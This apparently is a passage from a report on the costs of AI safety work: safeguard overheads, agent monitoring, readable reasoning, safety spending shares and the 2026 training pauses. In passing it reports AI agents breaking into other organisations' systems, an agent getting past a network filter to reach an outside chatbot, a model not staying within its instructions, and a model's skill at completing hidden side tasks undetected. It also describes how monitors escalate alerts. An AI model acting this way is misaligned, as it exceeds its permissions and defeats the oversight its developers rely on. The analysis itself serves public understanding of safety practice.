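Developers reduce this cost by storing text the model has already processed and charging less to read it again. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens for new input to Fable 5.1 but only $0.25 for stored input, so re-reading in the 200-step example costs about $10 instead of $400. Stored input used to cost $1 per million tokens, and Anthropic estimates that the 75% price cut lowers the cost of highly agentic work by up to 45%. This implies that re-reading was about 60% of the bill for such work (0.45 ÷ 0.75), compared with a third for typical use.

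Long tasks also take up machines and calendar time. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each of the 34 engineering and research tasks in FrontierSWE v2, so five attempts at every task could take one model up to 3,400 hours. Testers can run attempts side by side, as Kapoor and colleagues did on hundreds of virtual machines to cut weeks of testing to hours, but each attempt still takes just as long. Hiring people to do the same tasks for comparison also costs twice as much when the tasks take them twice as long.

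Falling prices offset some of this. Fable 5.1 costs about half as much per task as its predecessor at most settings of one coding benchmark. But once the best models pass nearly all of a test, evaluators have to move to harder and usually longer ones. Agents that work together or with other software raise the cost further. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system and then to several agents introduces many more sources of variation. Testers need more runs to average that variation out.

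### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic has published unusually clear figures for the cost of running a safeguard. Its Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check conversations with Claude, its family of models, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a set of written rules, or "constitution". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the first version, from 2025, with its replacement.

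| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Additional compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The saving comes mostly from checking cheaply first. Anthropic had found that a classifier which reads a request and its answer together works better than separate checks, but this raised compute by 50%. The 2026 system therefore starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. Only suspicious conversations go on to the expensive classifier. If the probe adds a fraction c₁ to the cost of every conversation, the expensive check adds c₂ and a fraction f of conversations needs it, the overhead is

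c₁ + f·c₂

Suppose the second check's overhead, c₂, is 50% and the probe's is close to zero. If we assume for illustration that 2% of conversations need the second check, the total overhead is 1%. It's acceptable for the probe to raise many false alarms, because it only passes conversations on to the second check and doesn't refuse anything itself.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, reports a 40-fold reduction in cost compared with the expensive combined classifier. Compared with the 2025 version, the reduction is about 24-fold.

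The fall in refusals is less certain than the fall in compute. The 0.38% figure is an increase over Claude without the classifiers, and Anthropic said in 2025 that the increase on real traffic was not statistically significant. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 1% overhead is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0. The fall in compute is too large for these differences in method to explain, but they may affect the measured size of the fall in refusals.

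### What OpenAI's 20% measures

In August 2026 OpenAI reported a much larger overhead for the monitoring it introduced after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its parameters, so the 20% is not a share of OpenAI's total compute or of the full cost of training a model. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

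The rule at that date covered all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it covered every use with tools. If monitored inference makes up a share m of a company's compute, a 20% overhead on it adds 0.2m to the total, which is 1% at m = 5% and 10% at m = 50%. OpenAI didn't publish its m, so outsiders can't convert the 20% into a share of its budget. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the company says it will not bill customers for the overhead.

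OpenAI's system also starts with detectors that use little compute and inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use far more compute to examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the staff who receive the most serious alerts can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The 20% covers the computers but not the staff on call or the research time lost to false alarms.

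OpenAI's figure is 20 times Anthropic's, but the two companies' systems do different jobs, so the gap doesn't measure how efficient their engineers are. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for a narrow range of dangerous content. OpenAI's monitors have to judge whether a long series of actions, each of which may be harmless alone, amounts to an intrusion or an attempt to defeat a safeguard.

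### From a percentage to a bill

Converting a percentage overhead into money requires the basic cost of a request. Suppose, for illustration, that a request has 2,000 tokens of new input and 400 tokens of output. At Fable 5.1's prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens, the customer pays 2 cents for the input and 2 cents for the output. If half of the 4-cent total covers compute, the developer's basic compute cost is 2 cents a request, or $20,000 per million requests. For N requests with a basic cost c and an overhead r, the additional compute costs N × c × r.

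Refusals also have a cost. Suppose nearly all the requests are harmless and a wrongful refusal wastes two minutes of a user's time, worth $1.

| Per million requests | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Additional compute | $4,740 | $200 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3,800 | 500 |
| Users' lost time | $3,800 | $500 |

On these assumptions, the 2025 system costs the developer more than it costs users, while the 2026 system costs users more than twice what it costs the developer. The result depends heavily on the assumed loss of $1, which is too high for a student who rephrases a question and may be far too low for an engineer whose automated job fails overnight.

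An overhead of 20% would add $4,000 per million requests of the same size. Requests that start long agentic tasks, which OpenAI's monitors cover, use much more compute than the example request, so the added cost per request would be higher.

### What users lose

Anthropic sells one model with two levels of safeguards, which shows some of what users lose to safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards restrict work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

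On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards alone account for the difference, since both products went through the same training. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap of about 5 points is probably real but could be considerably smaller or larger. Anthropic reports a single figure for the two products on most of its other published benchmarks.

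Fable 5.1 lost only 5 points partly because a blocked request can still get an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a weaker model usually takes over, currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Customers who build their own software on the model have to set up the switch to a weaker model themselves; otherwise a blocked request stops.

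Some blocked requests also cost the user money. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for it only if the reason is biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its output) or the development of advanced AI models. Anthropic says that billing for these refusals disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-alarm rates are lowest in these categories. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user pays for the input and for the part already written. The user pays separately for the weaker model's answer, minus a credit for text that model has to process from scratch.

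Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average when the model launched in June 2026. That average includes people who never work on restricted subjects as well as biologists who could hardly use the model, because Anthropic deliberately launched it with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. The company accepted a higher performance tax for biologists to avoid a time tax for everyone.

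In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. Users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the earlier safeguards. These figures are relative, so an 85% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of harmless requests to 3%, or from 1% to 0.15%. As R&D World pointed out, Anthropic published no absolute rate of false alarms for the biology safeguards and didn't say what its test set contained.

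The August update did not make Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. Scientists who need the full model must apply to the access programme for Mythos 5.1, which in September was open only to a set of US organisations and so excluded researchers elsewhere. Applicants have to complete paperwork and wait for access. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic has not published the price of Mythos 5.1, so outsiders can't tell whether vetted users also pay more.

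Safeguards can also conflict with customers' privacy, because a developer that keeps no record of conversations has less data to search for misuse. For business customers, Anthropic planned to store these records on cloud systems that the customer controls, introducing the change in phases from autumn 2026. The customer's staff would do any human review by default. This would protect confidential data, but it would also move some of the storage and labour from the developer to the customer.

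### The price of readable reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's intermediate reasoning may catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this kind of supervision as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and answers. Monitorability is the degree to which such supervision works. The monitorability tax is the capability a developer gives up, or the extra compute it uses, to preserve monitorability.

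The tax arises because the best-performing model may not be the one whose reasoning is easiest to read. Training that rewards only correct results could lead a model to reason in shorthand that people can't follow, and training that penalises suspicious thoughts could teach it to hide them. A developer can avoid these methods and accept a weaker model, or choose a smaller model that needs to write out more of its reasoning. Suppose a large model solves a problem with 1,000 tokens, and a smaller one needs 3,000 tokens at half the price per token. The smaller model costs 50% more per problem, and that 50% is the tax. If the smaller model can't solve the problem however long it reasons, the tax is a loss of capability.

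Estimating the tax requires measuring readability as well as capability. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a set of tests for readability in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and warn that monitorability may be fragile under different training methods, different data or continued growth in scale. Their metric, g-mean², multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

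OpenAI continues to rely on readable reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues called monitorability an important part of the company's safety strategy. They also released most of the test data, which saves other developers the cost of building their own. OpenAI's August 2026 rules extended monitoring to many more training runs and evaluations. But in the August announcement, OpenAI did not promise to choose a less capable model if a better one's reasoning became unreadable, nor did it set a limit on how much capability it would give up.

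Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If later models get better at both skills, the monitorability tax will rise, because developers will have to give up more capability to keep reasoning they can trust.

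## How much of their resources do developers spend on safety?

Developers rarely publish the share of their resources that goes to safety. Anthropic published part of this information on 17 September 2026. Soni reported for Reuters that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week of July went to safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track: how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well it oversees its agents.

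### What Anthropic measured

The sample week ran from 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety. The total covers only research and development, so it excludes the machines that answer customers' requests. It also excludes the separate compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

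A good deal of research makes a model both safer and more capable. According to Soni, Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced both equally. For example, training a model to admit when it doesn't know something makes it less misleading and more useful. If the two benefits were equal, none of the compute for that training run would count toward the 6%. Anthropic calls its figures conservative for this reason.

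These estimates are conservative as a measure of effort, but they may overstate the alignment tax, because a developer with no interest in safety would still do some of the work counted in the 6%.

Anthropic gave a second figure, 12%, and press reports disagree about what it is a share of. Soni wrote that the safety share rises to 12% for research carried out by AI itself, and Infobae, IT之家 and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gave the same interpretation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reported that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary wrote less specifically in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

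Soni's reading is almost certainly right. Three other outlets agree with it, but the stronger evidence is that Anthropic described both figures as conservative. Counting mixed work as capability work can make a safety share too low, but it can't affect how much compute AI-driven research used, so Anthropic's description would make no sense if EconoTimes' reading were right.

The two percentages together also limit how much of the research compute can be AI-driven. Let x be that share, and let r be the safety share of everything else. Then

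0.12x + r(1 − x) = 0.06

Because r can't be negative, x can't exceed 50%. If x were 25%, r would be 4%, and if x were 40%, r would be 2%. The share devoted to safety was thus at least twice as large in Anthropic's AI-driven research as in its research overall. A likely explanation is that the largest training runs fall outside the AI-driven part. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

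For the same reason, a single week is an unreliable sample. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a week, 6 of them on safety, and the next week starts a training run that uses another 50. Its safety share falls from 6% to 4% even though its safety work hasn't changed. Anthropic did the classification itself and describes these measures as prototypes. It plans to enable embedded evaluators to check them. These are outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

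### Narrow and broad definitions

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's public list of safety goals, covers four areas: security against theft and sabotage, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and policy. The July figure covers a narrower set of activities. A company that counted everything on the roadmap would report a higher share without doing more work.

How much higher depends on three quantities besides the total research compute R. Let a be the compute for research that is mainly about safety, b the compute for research that serves safety and capability equally, and c the compute for filters and monitors outside research. If the company counts a fraction λ of the mixed work as safety, its share is

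s = (a + λb + c) / (R + c)

Anthropic set λ to 0 and left out c. The table uses R = 100 and a = 6 to match Anthropic's result. Anthropic has not published values for b or c, so the table's values of b = 14 and c = 5 are assumptions for illustration.

| What counts as safety | Safety compute | Total compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mainly about safety | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| The same, plus half the mixed research | 13 | 100 | 13% |
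| The same, plus all the mixed research | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| All of that, plus filters and monitors | 25 | 105 | 24% |

The company in the table has the same machines and projects in every row, but its share ranges from 6% to 24% depending on the counting rule, and either figure could be cited truthfully. Comparisons between two companies are therefore useful only if both use the same row. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar data but acknowledges that no standard method exists. Until one does, the change in a single company's share under a fixed rule is more informative than the share itself.

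The choice of resource matters too. Policy work uses hardly any compute but plenty of salaries. Suppose a developer spends 80% of its research budget on compute and 20% on staff, and that safety takes 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff. Safety's share of the money is then

0.80 × 6% + 0.20 × 15% = 7.8%

Company accounts need not show how much a developer spends on safety, because US accounting rules require a company to state its total research and development expense but not the part that went to safety. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in late October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must submit before it sells shares to the American public. But an investor could learn exactly what Anthropic or OpenAI spent on research and still not know which row of the table it belonged in. A company that volunteered a safety figure would also have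 to choose its own definition of safety spending.

### Counting people

Staff numbers are no easier to establish. In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the leading developers how many people worked on safety, and they declined to say. The columnist then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. According to the column, which Mint republished, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people in safety-related work. It identified 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Nearly a third of them, 119, worked at Anthropic.

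The estimate could be too low or too high. According to the column, public data probably misses some relevant staff. But Glass.ai also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, schemes that pay people for reporting flaws. Both groups fit poorly with the column's description of the people counted as working full time on safety. The 11,000 employees also include staff of every kind, and if only half of them did technical work, the same 373 people would amount to 6.8% of the technical staff.

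OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that well over 119 of its staff worked mainly on making advanced AI less dangerous. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. None of the three offered an alternative figure. xAI did not reply.

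Anthropic has a point, because such a count must record an engineer who spends half the week on safety as either one safety worker or none. Mixed work causes the same problem when counting compute. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic had given a figure. If Glass.ai had missed half the safety staff, the true share would still be under 7%. For safety staff to make up a third of the workforce, Glass.ai would have to have missed about nine in every ten.

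Head counts are also a weak measure because software now does much of the checking. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system, which reviews what the company's research agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. If each took two hours, two or three full-time reviewers could handle them. This work would barely show up in a staff survey, even though about 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. Neither the head count nor the compute share can show whether 50 cases a week is enough human review.

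### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety resources in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of computing power, equal to 20% of its 2023 total. That is less than a fifth of all its computing power, which is how people often remember the pledge and how the column in Mint describes it. If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year (an assumed rate), the pledged amount would have been less than 7% of the 2024 total and about 2% of the 2025 total. But the pledge covered only one team. OpenAI's spending on filters, evaluations and other safety research would have been additional,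 so the 20% is not comparable with Anthropic's 6% either.

OpenAI apparently didn't keep even the smaller promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever had also left by then, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

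Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge, because the company did not publish how much compute it had secured or how much the team used. The public learned of the shortfall only from people who had left or were willing to talk to a reporter.

### The shifts of late 2026

Both companies moved resources towards safety in the second half of 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes some of this work. The company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It reassigned about 150 engineers as part of this effort and later moved about 100 technical staff.

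The first reassignment alone involved more people than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at Anthropic five months earlier. Either Anthropic more than doubled its safety workforce at once, or the count had missed many people, or the engineers went to security work that earlier definitions would have left out. All three explanations are probably partly true.

How much work Anthropic gives up depends on how long the reassignments last. If 150 engineers spend three months on security and then return to their old teams, Anthropic gives up about 38 engineer-years of their usual work. If they stay for two years, it gives up 300. The 6% compute share is from July, before either reassignment, so it doesn't reflect them.

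OpenAI has said it would move 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. That figure is an increase, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, which is a total. If safety already took 4% of OpenAI's compute, the move would bring it to between 9 and 14%; if it took 10%, to between 15 and 20%. OpenAI has not published the starting point. The new share would also depend on whether OpenAI counts its new monitoring as safety compute, which adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers. A company that counts monitoring could meet much of a 5 to 10% target by running monitors it had already decided to run.

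OpenAI has proposed a different kind of measure for public use. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the company released the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling value indicates progress. The figures may help outsiders judge how fast capabilities are growing, but they don't show what OpenAI spends on safety.

### At least one third

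In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This is the most prominent proposal for a minimum share.

Bengio and colleagues pointed out that companies were spending heavily on more powerful systems, while by one estimate only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They then listed problems that they didn't expect greater capability alone to solve, such as overseeing systems whose work people can't easily check, understanding how models reach their answers, and testing for dangerous abilities before they cause harm. Some of these need new scientific ideas, which take years to develop, so waiting until the danger is obvious would leave too little time.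 This argument supports spending much more on safety than developers did, but the paper contains no calculation that favors one third over a quarter or a half. Bengio and colleagues wanted spending on safety to be comparable to spending on capability, and a third is a round number that fits.

Under the narrow definition, a company in Anthropic's position with research compute fixed at 100 units would have to raise safety from 6 units to 33 and cut everything else from 94 to 67, a 29% reduction. To avoid that cut, it would need 47 units for safety and 141 in total. Under the broadest definition in the table, the same company would already be at 24% and could reach a third with much smaller cuts to other work. The proposal also covers "ethical use", so still more existing work would count. Companies and their critics could therefore argue for years about whether a firm had complied.

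The usual objection is that the share of spending that goes to safety doesn't measure how safe the resulting models are. Anthropic makes a mild form of this argument when it warns that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Its classifiers are a stronger example. Anthropic's spending on safeguards fell steeply when it cut their overhead from 23.7% to about 1%, and a spending rule would have counted that improvement against the company. Small teams can also achieve a lot. The column in Mint notes that roughly a dozen of Google DeepMind's 4,000 or so people did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize.

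That reply is correct about efficiency, but a classifier that needs less compute also frees compute for unsolved problems, and most of the problems Bengio and colleagues list are unsolved. Outsiders can't judge such research by the quality of a finished product, so the resources a company devotes to it are some of the little evidence they have about whether the company is trying. A very low share of resources for several years would be a bad sign, even if a high share proved nothing.

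A binding minimum would also change how companies label their work. A manager who has to show 33% would have an incentive to count a training run that makes the model both safer and more useful as safety work, and few outsiders could dispute the label. Setting the minimum as a fixed quantity of chips or working hours would remove the incentive to adjust the total, but companies would still be tempted to relabel work. The quantity would also have to be raised regularly, or it would shrink relative to the company as it grew, as OpenAI's 20% would have done.

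## Does safety work slow developers down?

The staff transfers of late 2026 must have delayed some work, because engineers who moved from training models to securing them stopped doing their old jobs. How much the transfers slowed developers depends on what "slow" means. Safety work may delay a release, slow a company's research so that its models improve less each month, or cause the company to lose its market position as rivals catch up or customers leave.

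Safety work could delay a release, slow research, or weaken a company's competitive position, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. A release can slip while researchers continue working at full speed on the next model. Research can stall without customers noticing if the company has a finished model it hasn't yet released. A company that loses time can keep its competitive position if its rivals lose just as much.

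Long safety tests don't always delay a release either. Suppose that a trained model needs P weeks of commercial preparation, such as arranging servers and writing documentation, and S weeks of safety tests and repairs. If the two run side by side, the safety work delays the release by

max(0, S − P)

weeks. With six weeks of commercial preparation, four weeks of tests add nothing and ten weeks add four. If the tests can only start once the preparation is over, all ten weeks count.

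### Shorter tests before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its evaluations more efficient.

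The cuts suggest that testing had been delaying releases, since a manager has little reason to shorten a test that isn't holding anything up. They also suggest that the remaining delay was short by 2025. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI saved the time through efficiency or by accepting more risk. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the work, and automation would have to be very good to find similar ones in a week. More than a year later, SecureBio still got only four days with Astra.

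### The pauses of 2026

The stoppages of 2026 lasted longer than those tests. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused deployment-related reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

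These pauses are good evidence that safety concerns interrupted research, but a poor guide to how much research the companies lost. In a two-week pause, a company loses about two weeks of the kind of training it paused, plus the time to restart. It loses less if its researchers use the idle machines for something else, and OpenAI hasn't published what its researchers did. Astra still reached its first customers on 3 September.

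The best example of a delayed release is GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The company halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's largest announced delay is to the pretraining of its next model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed this work by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post.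 Amodei added that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also stopped using new models that advance the frontier to do research on future models during the first 14 days after training, except for safety research.

Outsiders can't check the six-week figure because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. "November to January" could mean anything from about five to thirteen weeks. Tech Trenches does find some support for the claim in the S-1 prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, where the company told investors it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. A false statement in a prospectus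 carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something.

Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. By the end of the month it had paused the general release of new advanced models, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it had continued to update its existing lines. Customers may therefore not notice the training delay until the next model would have come out.

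### Losing ground to rivals

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between a ninth and a quarter of the six to twelve months that he thinks usually separate American from Chinese models.

Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and in October Amodei wrote on X that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic also warned in its S-1 that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce revenue. A prospectus lists anything that might go wrong, so the warning shows that Anthropic and its lawyers took the possibility seriously, not that it had happened. Amodei's statement is better evidence because it concerns a particular model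 and delay, although he benefits from a reputation for sacrifice.

Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The company says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a page on a partisan site. Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic may have let Google gain ground, but the releases and ranking are also consistent with Google finishing its models regardless of the pauses.

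An older delay shows how hard it is to trace such losses. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that safety concerns delayed the first Claude by about six months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that time and became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic still completed the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026, raising $81 billion. If it had released Claude first, it might have raised more, or customers might have trusted it less.

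Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether investors punish caution. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding them to its global lists. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month.

### When safety work saves time

Safety work may not slow developers down, because some safety methods improve the product, customers want reliable models, a reputation for caution attracts staff, and accidents also cause delays.

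The argument for a negative alignment tax rests mainly on the history of safety methods. Alignment researchers developed RLHF partly to make models follow human wishes, and it helped turn raw models such as GPT-3 into products people wanted, including InstructGPT. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) concludes that researchers should look for more such methods, because competing companies will adopt them without having to be persuaded or legally required to.

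A second example is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), which compared two ways of training a model to pick the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. One, outcome supervision, rewarded correct final answers. The other, process supervision, had people check every step, which is attractive for safety because it favours reasoning that humans endorse. The model solved 78.2% of the test problems with process supervision and 72.4% with outcome supervision, a result OpenAI described as a negative alignment tax. A negative tax can turn positive as the technology changes, however. When the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model in 2025, it found that scoring individual steps wasn't worth the extra computation at scale, and trained mostly on final answers.

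Once a safety method pays for itself, every developer uses it and people start calling it product development, so the work still called safety is mostly the part that doesn't pay for itself. Anthropic's accounting has this effect because it counts research as capability work when it serves safety and capabilities equally. A tally of current "safety" projects will therefore tend to make safety look more expensive than it has been historically. But the negative-tax argument also depends on whether the methods that future systems require will pay for themselves, and RLHF's success doesn't guarantee that they will.

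A business that gives an agent its passwords needs the agent to stay within its instructions, and GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did not do so reliably in OpenAI's tests. A developer that cared only about sales might also have postponed the model. If so, some of the delay was ordinary quality control, and the alignment tax is only the extra time beyond what a purely commercial developer would have taken.

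The same applies to Anthropic's six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own software and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Both measures also protect its trade secrets.

Safety work may speed up research by attracting staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in a practice once a few candidates had named it as their reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and neither essay includes figures.

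Accidents are the strongest part of the case. OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and the September one followed further trouble with its agents. Better controls beforehand might have avoided both. Suppose that extra precautions take w weeks and reduce the chance of a pause lasting L weeks from p₀ to p₁. They save time on average if

w < (p₀ − p₁)L

In a hypothetical case where one week of precautions cuts the chance of a six-week pause from 50% to 20%, the precautions save 1.8 weeks on average, for a net gain of 0.8 weeks. Precautions can also take more time than they save, since a company that already has few accidents gains little time from adding more.

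Anthropic's November delay fits this account less well, because Amodei says no incident caused it. But in September he had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The summer's accidents may have helped persuade Anthropic to raise its standard, though this is only a guess.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

Anthropic's models were improving unusually fast during these same months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

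Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's unusual access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

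The main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is the number of points the index has gained per year since October 2025, divided by the number it gained per year before then. The result depends a good deal on the models and assumptions used.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
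| AECI, other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure in its Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher than the one in the system card because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Infobae also reports that the estimate may be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

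METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI help with research, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the old one. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

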